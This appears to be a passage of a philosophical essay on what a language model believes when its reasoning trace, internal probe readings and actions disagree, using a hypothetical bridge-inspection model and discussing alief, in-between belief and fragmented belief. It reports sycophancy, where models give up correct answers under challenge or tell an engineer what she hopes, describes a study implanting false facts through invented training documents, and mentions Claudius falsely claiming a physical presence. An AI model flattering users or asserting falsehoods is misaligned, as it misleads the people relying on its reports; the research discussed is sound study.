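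Social pressure causes a more ordinary problem. If the engineer clearly hopes the bridge will pass, the model might write "passes" to please her. Pal and colleagues challenged models' answers to see whether the models defended confident answers more often than doubtful ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means they always did, GPT-4o averaged 0.836 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.436. On one factual test, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.891, which means it gave up its confident answers more readily than its doubtful ones. Even GPT-4o kept only 76.7% of its correct answers when challenged.

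A model's response to pressure therefore depends on both its confidence and its tendency to give way. Changing the pressure can separate the two. If the model is only complying, it should return to its original answer when someone with no stake in the bridge asks, whereas a real change of belief should also show up in later decisions.

The hardest problem for this view is how to weigh the trace, which is itself a form of behaviour. Smolin and Wilder's formula offers one way to do this. A type of response with a low slope reveals little about z, so it should count for little. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. However, that figure is for a probability stated after reasoning, not for the conclusion of the reasoning. A trace and the answer that follows it are also not independent, so their agreement counts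 for less.

Marley-Payne proposes that people believe things relative to a task, which would avoid the weighing. The bridge model could then believe "passes" when it writes reports and "fails" when it routes traffic. This describes both actions accurately, but it doesn't help the engineer predict what the model will do on a task she hasn't tried, and prediction was the main reason for caring about behaviour.

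### What the traffic plan reveals

Hunter's account seems to favour "fails", because diverting the lorries would serve a planner's goals if the bridge were unsafe, but diverting them would also make sense if the bridge were only slightly risky. Suppose a collapse would be 99 times as bad as a needless detour. Diverting the lorries is then worthwhile if the probability of failure is above 1 / (99 + 1), or 1%. A model that put that probability at 5% would write "passes" when asked for a verdict and still divert the lorries. The belief that the bridge will probably pass explains both actions, so the trace and the plan don't conflict. The probe's 0.9 doesn't fit that explanation, but on this view it matters only if it helps to predict what the model will do.

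The engineer needs decisions where either mistake would be about equally bad. She could offer the model an even bet on the result of a second load test, or ask whether to spend next month's budget on repairing this bridge or another that needs the work just as much if this one is sound. If the model keeps choosing as though the bridge will fail, it believes that the bridge fails, whatever it wrote in its trace. If it does so only when deciding about the lorries, it believes that the bridge passes and is being careful.

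## Alief and belief

There is another way, besides caution, to reconcile the model's verdict with its traffic plan. A person can be sure that something is safe and still shrink from it. Tamar Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, called the state behind such reactions an alief. Using her idea, we could say that the bridge model has one belief about the bridge and another state that only resembles a belief.

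### A walkway, some fudge and a missing wallet

In 2007, a glass walkway opened 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. A reporter saw one visitor gripping the glass wall with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, afraid to move towards the middle. Gendler argues that people who walk out on the walkway believe the glass will hold, since they wouldn't step onto it if they had any real doubt. But the view through the floor sets off fear and an urge to retreat, which she puts into words as "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

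The psychologist Paul Rozin gave people good chocolate fudge, then offered them two more pieces, one shaped like a disc and the other like dog faeces. They knew both pieces were the same fudge, but were very reluctant to eat the second. Gendler also gives an example from her own life. She had left her wallet at home in New Haven and had to borrow cash from a friend in Baltimore. While telling him she needed the cash because she didn't have her wallet, she searched her bag for the wallet to put the cash in.

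In each case, Gendler thinks the person clearly believes what they say when asked, what they would bet on, and what they use to work out what else is true. An alief is a different state that combines a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act. On the walkway, these are the sight of a drop, fear, and muscles preparing to step back. Experience or evolution has linked the three, so something in the person's surroundings or thoughts can trigger them all at once.

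A word can trigger an alief regardless of what the sentence around it means. In a 1990 experiment, Rozin's participants watched someone pour sugar into two bottles. They then labelled the bottles themselves, one "sucrose, table sugar" and the other "not sodium cyanide, not poison", but were still reluctant to drink from a cup sweetened from the second bottle. Gendler concludes that the word "cyanide" triggered the reaction despite the "not" before it.

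This is also why evidence doesn't change an alief the way it should change a belief. Someone who learns that the walkway is safe ought to stop believing that it is dangerous, but the fear comes from old associations and fades only with practice. Nagel (2011), in *Gendler on alief*, identifies two essential features of alief. Its representation doesn't have to meet a standard of accuracy, and it can lead to action without a desire. A belief leads to action only when combined with a desire, but the drop makes visitors flinch even if they badly want to cross.

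### Deception, self-deception, doubt and forgetting

Gendler first rules out more familiar explanations, such as deception. A card player with a winning hand may pretend to have a losing one, but Rozin's participants weren't trying to mislead anyone. We can't be as sure of that with a model, which might have written "passes" to please the engineer. To rule this out, she would first have to check what the model writes when it has nobody to please.

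People on the walkway don't seem to be deceiving themselves, because they readily say that it is safe. A self-deceived parent, by contrast, can't face the evidence of a child's crime and avoids admitting it even in private. The engineer could ask the model why it kept lorries off a bridge it had passed as safe. If the model openly acknowledged the mismatch, it wouldn't be behaving like a self-deceiver, although it might only be describing its own earlier text.

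Doubt is harder to exclude for the model than for people in the human examples. Rozin found that people throw darts less accurately at pictures of people they like. Gendler points out that the throwers aren't gambling with a friend's safety, and don't feel relieved afterwards that the friend is unhurt. She also imagines crossing a glass bridge to save her child, and says she would shudder even though she was certain it would hold. For the model, however, a small doubt could be reason enough to divert the lorries. The engineer could remove that reason by asking about driverless vehicles on a bridge due for demolition, where a collapse would do no harm. If the model had only been doubtful, it would stop avoiding the bridge, but an automatic aversion would persist.

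Forgetting is the easiest to rule out. Gendler was thinking about her missing wallet when she reached for it. The word "passes" is still in the model's input when it plans the traffic. That doesn't guarantee that the verdict affects the plan, but the engineer can have the model restate the verdict immediately before planning.

### Mandelbaum's dilemma

In *Against Alief*, Mandelbaum asks whether aliefs are a new kind of mental state or familiar states under a new name. He discusses an earlier version of the bottle experiment, in which one label simply read "Sodium Cyanide". Participants again knew that both bottles held sugar, but they hesitated to drink from the bottle with that label. Gendler describes the content of their alief as "cyanide, dangerous, avoid". Mandelbaum asks whether this is a proposition, which can be true or false, or just a series of associated ideas.

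If an alief's representational content is a proposition, such as "that bottle contains cyanide", the alief looks like an unconscious belief. Feeling and readiness to act don't distinguish aliefs from beliefs, because the belief that there is a tiger in one's bed also comes with fear and a readiness to run. Something in the surroundings can trigger that belief too.

If an alief is only a series of associations, it can't explain why participants avoided that bottle and not the window or the experimenter. Mandelbaum compares this case with an association between warmth and friendliness. If holding a warm cup of coffee makes someone friendlier, it makes them friendlier in general, not just towards the cup.

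Associations can't explain inferences either. People will pay extra for clothing that a celebrity they admire has worn, but washing it greatly reduces the extra amount they will pay. They seem to reason unconsciously that washing removes whatever the celebrity left behind. Mandelbaum argues that their attitude must have propositional content to combine with what they know about washing in this way. He suspects that such people hold contradictory beliefs, one of them unconscious and irrational.

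Gendler allows that an alief's representation may be propositional, so she could accept much of this. She would then need another way to distinguish alief from belief. Mandelbaum thinks the most promising candidate is that evidence changes beliefs, while only something like habit changes aliefs. But he notes that some researchers, himself included, doubt that beliefs respond to evidence so reliably.

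The argument about the bottle applies to the model too. Suppose the engineer asks about several bridges, and her descriptions all mention cracks and heavy loads. If those words only triggered a general caution by loose association, the model would avoid all of the bridges. If it avoids only the one with bad measurements, its internal state must connect failure with that bridge in particular.

### Habits that learn and opinions that don't

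Schwitzgebel objects that Gendler exaggerates the contrast between alief and belief, since automatic reactions can also adjust quickly to new information. Someone who starts parking in a new place soon walks towards it after work without thinking, sometimes from the first day. Someone who learns that "LOL" means "laughing out loud", not "lots of love", starts to react differently to it. Like Marley-Payne, Schwitzgebel adds that sincere opinions can resist evidence. He imagines that Juliet's egalitarian judgment is tied to her politics, and thinks many people who share her values would be slow to revise it if the evidence changed. He sees no fundamental divide between rational and associative processes.

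Gendler's later work suggests a reply. In a passage that Nagel quotes, Gendler calls belief "subject to immediate revision" when a person's overall evidence changes. This is a standard that beliefs ought to meet but can fall short of. A stubborn opinion would then be a defective belief, whereas a fear of heights that survives reassurance doesn't violate the standard. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes a similar point about truth. A false belief is defective as a belief because it is false, even if it gives someone confidence in the kitchen.

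The reply keeps the distinction between alief and belief but makes it harder to apply. If a belief can fail to respond to evidence and still be a belief, we can't identify one just by checking whether it changes when the evidence does. It is also unclear what would make a model's internal state subject to the standard that it should respond to evidence, since training rewards answers that people like as well as correct ones. Responding to evidence is therefore better treated as a sign of belief than as its definition.

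Nagel's point about desire suggests another way to tell belief from alief. A hungry animal goes after hidden food, and a full one with the same information may not, so the animal's state seems to combine with desire as a belief would. The state may still be only an alief if belief requires the ability to distinguish appearance from reality and the animal lacks it. We could test the bridge model in a similar way by telling it that a film company wants a bridge that will collapse under a lorry. If the model believes that this bridge fails, it should now recommend it, whereas if it has only an aversion to the bridge, it should keep avoiding it.

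### Which state would be the alief?

Treating the trace as the belief and the model's quick internal leaning as the alief is the more obvious way to apply the distinction. According to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, beliefs inform slow reasoning while aliefs guide fast reactions. A trace is slow and stepwise, whereas a probe can often recover an answer before the trace begins. On this reading, which is a version of the pro-judgment view, the bridge model would believe what it had worked out, and a quick reaction to the measurements would explain both the 0.9 and the diverted lorries.

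But a model's internal leaning toward an answer can change as quickly as a belief. In the Python example from Boppana and colleagues, the probe's early answer looked like a habit, but it switched when the difference between the two versions of the language came up in the trace. By contrast, a visitor's fear of heights doesn't usually disappear when someone mentions the steel supports.

Alternatively, the internal state could be the belief, and the trace could be a habit. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) collects evidence that would support this. Models can sometimes recall and use an intermediate fact before they write it down, and researchers have improved models' reasoning by steering their internal states instead of adding to the text. On this view, a model that has learned from many worked solutions might write "let me check the girders" out of habit, as Gendler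 reached for her wallet. But the paper treats a probe reading only as evidence of when information appears, unless an intervention shows that the information has an effect.

The order of events favours different answers for different models. On the easier test, DeepSeek-R1's written reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe's output, as we would expect if the text lagged behind the belief. In GPT-OSS, Boppana and colleagues found that the reconsiderations appeared to come before the shifts, which suggests that writing down a doubt may have helped to change the internal state.

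Much of Gendler's description of alief doesn't carry over to models. We have no good evidence that a model feels fear, and it has no muscles to prepare. Gendler allows for aliefs without an obvious feeling or movement, but places all of them in the brain of a conscious subject. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) describes a substitute for feeling, a state that encourages or discourages some behaviour without conscious experience. A model's equivalent of readiness to act might be a raised probability of writing certain words. But any internal state that affects a model's output makes some words more likely, so this wouldn't separate aliefs from beliefs. Mandelbaum raises the same objection about people, since merely thinking of a penguin makes them quicker to say "penguin".

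### Supplying new evidence

That leaves the response to evidence, which the engineer can test. Suppose she has the model end its trace with the probability that the bridge will fail, and it writes 0.1 while the probe gives 0.9. She then tells the model that a faulty gauge had exaggerated the strain on the girders, has it write a new trace, and compares each number with its earlier value.

| Probe reading | Stated probability | What the result favours |
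|---|---|---|
| Changes | Stays the same | The internal state is the belief and the trace is habit |
| Stays the same | Changes | The trace is the belief and the internal state is an alief |
| Changes | Changes | Neither is an alief by this test |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Neither responds, or the model has ignored the correction |

The size of the change matters too. By the ordinary rules of probability,

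new odds of failure = old odds × P(evidence | fails) / P(evidence | passes)

A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. If the news about the gauge is 18 times as likely when the bridge is sound, the odds become 9 to 18, and the probability should fall to about 0.33. By the same calculation, the stated 0.1 should fall to about 0.006. This calculation applies to the probe only if its reading behaves like a probability, which the engineer would have to check first.

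She also needs to add information that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the bridge. A counterpart to Rozin's label would be a note that inspectors had found no cracks, no rust and no corrosion. The note should weaken a belief that the bridge fails, but its alarming words might strengthen an alief.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses a similar design for forecasts. It removes real evidence from a prompt or inserts misleading evidence, then measures how far the model's stated probability and an internal probe's output shift. It assumes that a faithful trace will change visibly whenever the stated probability shifts a lot. The design has two limits as a test of belief. The probe estimates whether the model's answer is correct, not whether the event will happen. The paper also measures only the size of each shift, so a shift in the wrong direction counts as much as one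 in the right direction.

In an earlier study, *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured only how new evidence changed probe readings. They tested versions of Llama 2 and OLMo, which predate reasoning models, by placing premises before a statement. For example, the premise might be that four children are playing in water, and the statement that the children are wet. On school science questions, one probe for the smaller Llama 2 model gave an average reading of 0.50 without premises, 0.78 when the premises supported the statement, and 0.24 when they contradicted it.

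Those changes are in the right direction, but irrelevant text also moved the readings. The researchers compared the two effects with

error = |p(irrelevant premise) − p(no premise)| / |p(relevant premise) − p(no premise)|

If a relevant premise raises the reading from 0.50 to 0.70 and an irrelevant one raises it to 0.60, the error is 0.5. For the same probe, the average error was 0.90 with unrelated premises and 1.04 with random characters, so random characters moved the reading about as far as relevant premises did. A probe of the same type had average errors of 0.58 and 0.52, respectively, after training on examples that included premises. The formula doesn't account for the direction of a change, so part of the error may be noise that cancels out over many examples. But an engineer would learn little from one change in the reading after one message.

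Schouten and colleagues also shifted the activations for a premise along the probe's direction towards "false". Statements that followed from the premise then scored lower, by around ten percentage points at most, and statements that contradicted it scored higher. This looks more like inference than alief, although the researchers measured the effect using the same direction they had altered, rather than the model's written output.

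They also found that, in its later layers, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo was more sensitive than the base version to whether the prompt labeled a premise correct or incorrect. This suggests that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even against its own assessment. In the bridge test, the probe's reading might therefore fall simply because the trace contained the assertion "passes".

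Lampinen and colleagues found larger changes in a newer model, Gemma 3. They told the model it was "opposite day" and asked it to answer questions with the reverse of the truth. After a few exchanges, their classifier scored false answers as more factual than true ones. They then added opposite-day examples to the classifier's training data so that it would track the facts rather than the expected reply. The retrained classifier's scores still reversed on the chakra conversation, even though a different model had written that script. The scores swung back and forth on a script in which two models argued about whether they were conscious.

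The chakra conversation contained no good evidence about chakras. A state that reverses in response to it changes easily, but for bad reasons, much as the word "cyanide" on a label can put someone off sugar. However, a science-fiction story had a much weaker effect when the prompt clearly presented it as a story. Gendler's aliefs are less sensitive to whether something is fiction. One of her examples is a man who shrieks at the slime in a horror film although he knows it isn't real.

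### Models that only associate

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models think at all, they think only by association. Their test for association comes from psychology. Someone who got sick after eating a certain fish may feel queasy when they smell it again, even if they know that poison on the fish was to blame. Extinction weakens such an association, as when a bell rings many times without the food that used to follow. So does counterconditioning, which attaches an opposite reward or penalty. Under the test, a step from one thought to another is probably associative if only these methods, and not reasons, can directly change it.

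They then consider ways to change a model's behavior. Further training on new text resembles extinction. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will stop writing "furiously" after "sleep" after enough training on Wikipedia. Training on human ratings resembles counterconditioning, because low scores discourage replies such as "that's a stupid question". Changing how randomly the software picks words doesn't target any particular step, so it doesn't count.

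Conversation is the difficult case. If a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues accept that this looks like learning and not much like association. They reply that a thinker can act on a reason only if the thinker believes it. They argue that a model's beliefs would be in its weights, which a conversation doesn't change.

If they are right, even a model that responded perfectly to the news about the gauge wouldn't be responding to a reason, because the news arrives in conversation. The trace and the internal lean would both come from association, and the model would have no belief for an alief to conflict with.

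The claim about weights is the weakest part of the argument. It implies that a model can't believe anything it has only just read, including the measurements of the bridge. Yet a person who can no longer form lasting memories can still believe what they are reading and act on it sensibly. Gottlieb and colleagues also don't discuss reasoning traces, in which a model writes premises and then uses them. Schouten and colleagues' intervention fits the argument poorly too, because it lowered the scores of statements that the premise supported and raised those of statements it contradicted. A simple link between ideas wouldn't produce that pattern, although a more elaborate set of associations might.

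The alief view could still fail for the bridge model even if the model responds to reasons. The probe reading and the stated probability might both change by sensible amounts whenever the engineer supplied good evidence, yet still disagree about whether the bridge fails. Neither state would then behave like an alief, and the engineer couldn't use sensitivity to evidence to decide which one is the model's belief.

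## The case that there is no single belief to find

If both of the bridge model's states respond sensibly to evidence and still disagree, it may be a mistake to ask which one is the belief, because that question assumes the model has exactly one belief about the load test. Some philosophers reject that assumption about people, and an experiment that planted false facts in language models is a good case for comparing their views.

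### A model with two laws of gravity

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked whether a model can come to believe a falsehood or only learns to repeat it. They tried to implant false claims that ranged from plausible recent news to obvious errors. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Another was that gravity follows an inverse-cube law instead of Newton's inverse-square law, so that doubling the distance between two bodies would cut the pull between them to an eighth instead of a quarter.

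The researchers' most successful method was to train the model on invented documents. For each claim, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. A language model used this description to generate 40,000 documents, including textbooks, news articles and academic papers. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried asserting the claim in the prompt and editing particular weights in the network.

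They measured the depth of a belief in three ways. The first was generality, or whether the model used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it. The cake model, for example, had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The second was robustness. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

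The third measure was internal representation. The researchers trained a linear probe on 200 ordinary true and false answers, then applied it to the implanted claims. An implanted claim passed if the probe classified the false statement as true and the matching true statement as false.

Models trained on the documents usually did well on all three measures. Models given the claim only in a prompt also used it in their work, and their probe readings changed, but they often gave it up when challenged. A prompt can therefore change a probe reading even if the model would abandon the claim when challenged.

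Training on documents worked least well for the most obvious falsehoods. A model trained on documents describing a false inverse-cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, and the law affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked the model to critique a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

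A request for criticism implies that something in the text is wrong, so the model might just have picked a sentence to reject. But the same request usually failed to expose the more plausible falsehoods, so the gravity model had probably kept some knowledge of the true law. The probe results don't settle which law it represented as true, because Slocum and colleagues report them for groups of claims, and the results were weakest for the obviously false group.

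### Partly believing

Schwitzgebel would say that the gravity model is in between believing the false law and not believing it. He reaches the same verdict about Juliet, the egalitarian professor with biased reactions. He argues from the idea that a belief is a cluster of dispositions. In the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example, someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin says so and objects when others deny it, and also skates warily, shudders and imagines disasters. A person can have some of these dispositions without the others.

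We deal with other clusters of this kind without insisting on a yes or no. Schwitzgebel describes a computer that is almost always stable but tends to crash after a print job. If his son wants to play games on it, he can say it is stable, and if a friend wants to print her dissertation, he can say it isn't. Someone who wants a full description needs to know when it crashes. Schwitzgebel thinks representationalists should accept in-between beliefs too, because a representation can play only part of the role of a belief.

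Being in between believing something and not believing it is different from being unsure. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, imagines Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it to a friend over lunch. But when he slouches home late with bloodshot eyes, she accuses him and sees through his denials. It would be wrong to call her 60% confident, because she is quite confident on both occasions. Similarly, if the bridge model states a 0.1 probability of failure and the probe gives 0.9, an average of 0.5 would indicate uncertainty that neither reading shows.

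Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, objects that someone with a mixed pattern of dispositions can still have an ordinary belief. He imagines a prankster who skates warily on thin ice but warns nobody, because he wants to see someone fall through. The prankster lacks several of the dispositions on Ryle's list, yet he is sure that the ice is thin. Rowbottom also asks how anyone could measure the proportion of dispositions a person has, when the list may be endless.

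Schwitzgebel can answer the first point by saying that the prankster's motive excuses his silence. A similar explanation might apply to the gravity model if it knew the true law but had learned to write physics solutions as though it didn't. In that case, telling it to answer according to what it actually believes should make it use the true law again. Slocum and colleagues gave their models this instruction, and it only slightly reduced agreement with the implanted claims overall. That is evidence against a hidden true belief in most of the models, but the evidence is less clear for the gravity model, since some of the obviously false claims held up poorly when the models were challenged.

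The objection about counting is harder to answer. Schwitzgebel says that some dispositions are more central than others and that context determines which ones matter, so his theory gives no general score. But his judgments depend on how widely someone's conduct departs from the belief. He agrees that a person trembling on a high glass floor still believes it will hold, because the departure is narrow. By that standard, a model that passed the bridge and was wary only about lorries would believe that the bridge passes. If the model also budgeted for repairs and bet on failure, it would be somewhere between believing and not believing.

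### Changing with the context

Rowbottom suggests that in-between believing may just be a degree of belief that is very sensitive to context. On this shifting view, the gravity model believes in the inverse-cube law while it calculates and stops believing in it when someone asks for criticism. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, writes a person's degree of belief as

D(p | b)

Here p is a proposition and b is the person's background information. He applies this to Kaipeng, a character of Schwitzgebel's, who has sincerely accepted the Stoic view that death is not bad but trembles on the battlefield. Suppose D(death is bad | death is imminent) is 0.9 and D(death is bad | death is not imminent) is 0.1. When Kaipeng realises that death is imminent, his background information changes, and his degree of belief that death is bad rises from 0.1 to 0.9. For the gravity model, the request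 to find errors could be the new information that lowers its degree of belief in the false law.

A degree of belief might also change while the information stays the same. Antonio, another of Schwitzgebel's characters, feels certain of God's involvement when a child is born but finds the idea foolish when the church gossips invade his house. Rowbottom thinks Antonio's mood may alter his degree of belief directly. Models may have no moods, but steering would be a rough counterpart, since it leaves the text the model reads unchanged.

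Schwitzgebel objects that the shifting view leaves out a person's general attitude. Juliet must believe something about race even while she mows the lawn and thinks about other things. She can also have both reactions at once, as when she undervalues a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion.

Rowbottom replies to the first point that Juliet's degree of belief may be steady most of the time and change only when something triggers it. He says of the essay that she could be mistaken about how strongly she believes in equality. Her degree of belief might also fluctuate too fast for anyone to notice, since nobody can measure a person's belief at a single instant.

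That last reply is easier to test on a language model, because researchers can record its activations at every token. Suppose the probe gave 0.9 for "fails" at every token while the model wrote that the bridge passes. Rapid switching would then be a poor explanation, if the probe measures belief at all. If the reading swung back and forth, the shifting view would look much better. The gravity case supports Rowbottom better because the model calculates and criticises on different occasions. He claims only that shifting is a serious possibility for many mismatches, not that it explains them all.

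### Two beliefs at once

One could also say that the gravity model believes both laws. Schwitzgebel attributes this contradictory belief view to Brie Gertler, though he isn't certain that she holds it. He suggests that its appeal comes from treating either sincere assertion or a general pattern of spontaneous reactions as enough for belief. Someone who sincerely asserts a proposition but generally reacts as if it were false can then believe both the proposition and its opposite.

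Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, gives a reason to expect such conflicts. If you ask someone whether they believe it is raining and they look out of the window, they form a new judgment, which may differ from what they believed when you asked. She compares this to answering "Are your toes wiggling?" by wiggling them. Similarly, a model that has to assess a law might form a new verdict while still holding an older belief. Gertler is neutral about whether momentary judgments count as beliefs.

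Schwitzgebel objects that "Juliet believes both" conveys very little. To make sense of it, we have to add that she is egalitarian in some respects and not in others, and he thinks this already amounts to saying that she is in between believing and not believing.

The fragmented minds that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe are a more developed version of the idea. Fragmentation helps with a problem in a standard way of modelling belief, which represents a person's beliefs by a set K of possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could be. The rule is

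S believes p if and only if p is true in every world in K

Gravity can't follow both an inverse-square law and an inverse-cube law in the same world, so K would be empty for someone who believed in both. Every claim is trivially true in every member of an empty set, so this person would count as believing everything. Fragmentation avoids this by using more than one set. The gravity model could have one set of inverse-cube worlds for calculating and another of inverse-square worlds for criticising, and neither would be empty.

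*Fragmentation and Higher-Order Evidence* notes that David Lewis defended a version of this view in 1982 and Andy Egan in 2008. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, add that to explain someone's behaviour, we need to say both what information they have and when they can access it. On their approach, the gravity model may have information about both laws, with the task determining which it can use.

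It is tempting to look for the two stores in the model's weights, since the true law came from its original training and the false one from the invented documents. Slocum and colleagues used a training method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them:

weights in use = original weights + correction

But the network uses this sum for every token, whatever the task. If the model has fragments, they must come from how it retrieves information in different contexts, and researchers would have to look for them in its activations.

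The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds fragmentation promising but calls it a "crude simplification". He considers a chess player who doesn't realise that a move allows an easy checkmate. The player knows the rules and the position but fails to put the information together, and simply dividing that information into separate stores may not capture how this happens.

Fragments are also suspiciously easy to add, because we can always explain inconsistent behaviour by proposing another one. *Beliefs and biases* (Spaulding, 2021) lists fragmented belief among the revisionary notions that philosophers have used to classify implicit biases as beliefs. A proposed fragment is more convincing if it predicts behaviour on tasks that nobody used to identify it. The gravity model provides some evidence of this kind, because the false law influenced its estimates about distant planets as well as its answers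 to physics problems.

### When there may be no fact of the matter

In *The Limits of the Doxastic*, Crane and Farkas (2022) question an assumption behind many of these debates, that the unconscious mind is already sorted into beliefs, desires and other familiar states. They suggest that Juliet might believe in racial equality but prefer white students, and let her likes and dislikes affect her marking. Or she might mark strictly on merit but be ambivalent about the intellectual merits of the races. We could look for evidence in whether her preferences sway her on matters unrelated to race. But her dispositions as a whole might fit both descriptions, and then nothing would make one correct rather than the other.

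Crane and Farkas go further than Schwitzgebel, who places Juliet between believing and not believing. They think her state might also be partway between a belief and something else, such as a preference.

Crane and Farkas also describe Sally, who wonders whether it is wrong to buy dairy products. She is certain that cows suffer but can't accept that a cow's life matters as much as a person's. Her children like cheese. Sometimes she buys milk from a farm that claims to treat its animals well, but she never looks into the details. After thinking it over, she might decide that she doesn't really believe farm animals matter enough for her to change her habits, or she might become a vegan. Crane and Farkas argue that there doesn't have to be a fact about whether she has discovered what she already believed or made up her mind.

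They compare a conscious judgment to a scientific model, which simplifies something messy to make sense of it. They compare the unconscious to a swamp in which things have grown together, so that pulling one out may break or change it.

A reasoning trace might similarly produce a definite verdict from dispositions that didn't contain one. When Slocum and colleagues had models reason before answering, models that settled on the true or the false version early in the trace rarely reversed that conclusion. This could be because writing the conclusion fixed the belief, or because models merely tend to agree with their own earlier text. The comparison may also fail because Crane and Farkas assign this ordering role to consciousness, which a language model may not have.

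The main weakness of their argument is that it shows only that there may be no fact in a given case. Juliet is fictional, so her story can leave out whatever would decide the matter. With a real model, researchers can test thousands of situations, including ones designed to separate a belief about the bridge from an aversion to risk. They could reasonably conclude that there is nothing more to find only if careful tests kept supporting both descriptions.

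Whether a model has a belief or a preference can matter in practice. Crane and Farkas point out that evidence and argument are the way to change a belief but may not change a preference. Learning that a gauge is faulty should therefore change the traffic plan if the plan comes from a belief, but perhaps not if the model has acquired a tendency to choose long detours.

### The network, the instance and the persona

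A contradiction requires a single believer, since two people who disagree aren't contradicting themselves. In a language model, the believer could be at least three things: the trained network, an instance (one run of that network on a particular conversation), or the persona (the character the model plays, such as a helpful assistant).

Some apparent contradictions disappear once we say which of these holds the belief. In Arcuschin and colleagues' paired comparisons, for example, two instances disagree, and the network may have no standing belief on the question. Shevlin (2026) observes in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that many beliefs a model acquires from a user last only for one conversation, or stay within that user's account if the system has a memory. Any belief about the bridge therefore belongs most naturally to the instance.

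Specifying which persona holds a belief can also help resolve apparent contradictions. Shevlin describes an instance of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, that Anthropic had run a small vending business in its offices. Claudius claimed to have visited an address in person and planned to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. If we attribute the belief that it could wear a blazer to the Claudius character, that belief doesn't conflict with the same network's statements elsewhere that it is a language model.

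Shevlin warns that role-play usually requires a player. A character on stage sounds angry because an actor intends to portray anger. An assistant can stay in character while it searches the web and works with other programs, which is hard to explain if nothing behind the character has beliefs or goals. Shevlin thinks early models were more like a Surrealist parlour game in which each person adds to a drawing after seeing only a fragment of it. With current assistants, even if we know what the character believes, we still need to ask what the player believes.

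In the gravity case, specifying whether an instance, the network or a persona holds the belief does not resolve the conflict. If one instance solves a physics problem and another criticises a text, neither has to contradict itself. But the network they share learned both laws in training, so it is disposed both to use the false law and to reject it. Saying that a physicist persona believes one law and a critic persona believes the other only renames the fragments, unless the prompts introduce different characters. A more direct test would have one instance solve an orbit problem with the false law and then criticise its own working.

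The bridge contradiction doesn't disappear either, because one instance wrote both the verdict and the traffic plan without changing character. If the engineer had asked the model to play a reassuring inspector when it gave the verdict, "passes" could be attributed to the inspector rather than the model.

### What a detailed answer would tell the engineer

Schwitzgebel argues that a careful description has definite content, though an engineer who asks what the model believes may feel that it evades her question. The description states where someone fits the usual pattern for a belief, where they depart from it, whether the departures form a recognisable pattern, and which dispositions matter for the purpose at hand. It makes more claims than a yes or no does, so it can be wrong in more ways.

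Suppose the engineer makes 40 more requests, each in a fresh copy of the same conversation so that the answers can't influence one another. In 20 of them, she asks for a report on the load test. In the other 20, she asks the model to allocate traffic or money, with the stakes set so that either mistake would be equally bad. The model treats the bridge as sound in 19 of the reports but in only 2 of the allocations. She can then compare how many responses fit each description.

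| Description | Reports | Allocations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It believes that the bridge passes | 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 21 of 40 |
| It believes that the bridge fails | 1 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 40 |
| It reports a pass but allocates as though the bridge fails | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 37 of 40 |

She wrote the detailed description after seeing the results, which gives it an unfair advantage here, so she needs to test it on new requests. The description predicts that the model will tell a journalist that the bridge passed and will send a heavy crane by another route.

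An application for repair funds is a harder test because it both reports the result and asks for money. To predict what the model will write, the engineer has to find out why it treats the two groups of tasks differently. Perhaps it repeats its earlier verdict in reports but goes back to the measurements when it makes a plan. She could check this by deleting the verdict from the conversation and asking for another report. If so, the model should now report that the bridge fails. An explanation like this lets her predict what the model will do on an untried task, which Marley-Payne's task-relative beliefs do not.

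Short answers are still useful when the context makes their meaning clear. Schwitzgebel would let us say that Juliet believes in equality if we only want to know which side she will take in a debate. He thinks a black student advising another about whether to take Juliet's class can fairly say that she doesn't believe in it. Likewise, the engineer can tell the press office that the model thinks the bridge passes, and tell a haulage firm that it thinks the bridge fails. She should check the load test herself before deciding whether to open the bridge.

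The probe's reading of 0.9 belongs in the description only if it helps her predict something that the model's earlier verdict and traffic plan don't. For example, the reading might rise before the model diverts the crane and stay low before it writes to the journalist that the bridge is safe. If the reading is 0.9 in both cases, it doesn't help her predict which response the model will give.

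## Whether a probe reads a belief or the words about to be written

Whether the 0.9 helps the engineer predict anything depends partly on the probe's target, which is what its builders trained it to predict. The target might be whether a statement is true, what final answer the model will give, or what it will write next. Suppose a trace has reached the words "A cautious inspector would say that this bridge". The next word will be "fails", the model's final answer will be "passes", and the bridge is in fact unsound. At that token, a perfect probe for the next word would output "fails", and so would a perfect probe for the truth, though for unrelated reasons. A perfect probe for the final answer would output "passes".

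### Predicting an answer that nobody has reached

A teacher watches a pupil start to multiply 347 by 26 and sees her copy the first number as 341. The teacher can already predict that the pupil will get 8,866, but the pupil doesn't yet believe this is the answer, because she hasn't worked it out.

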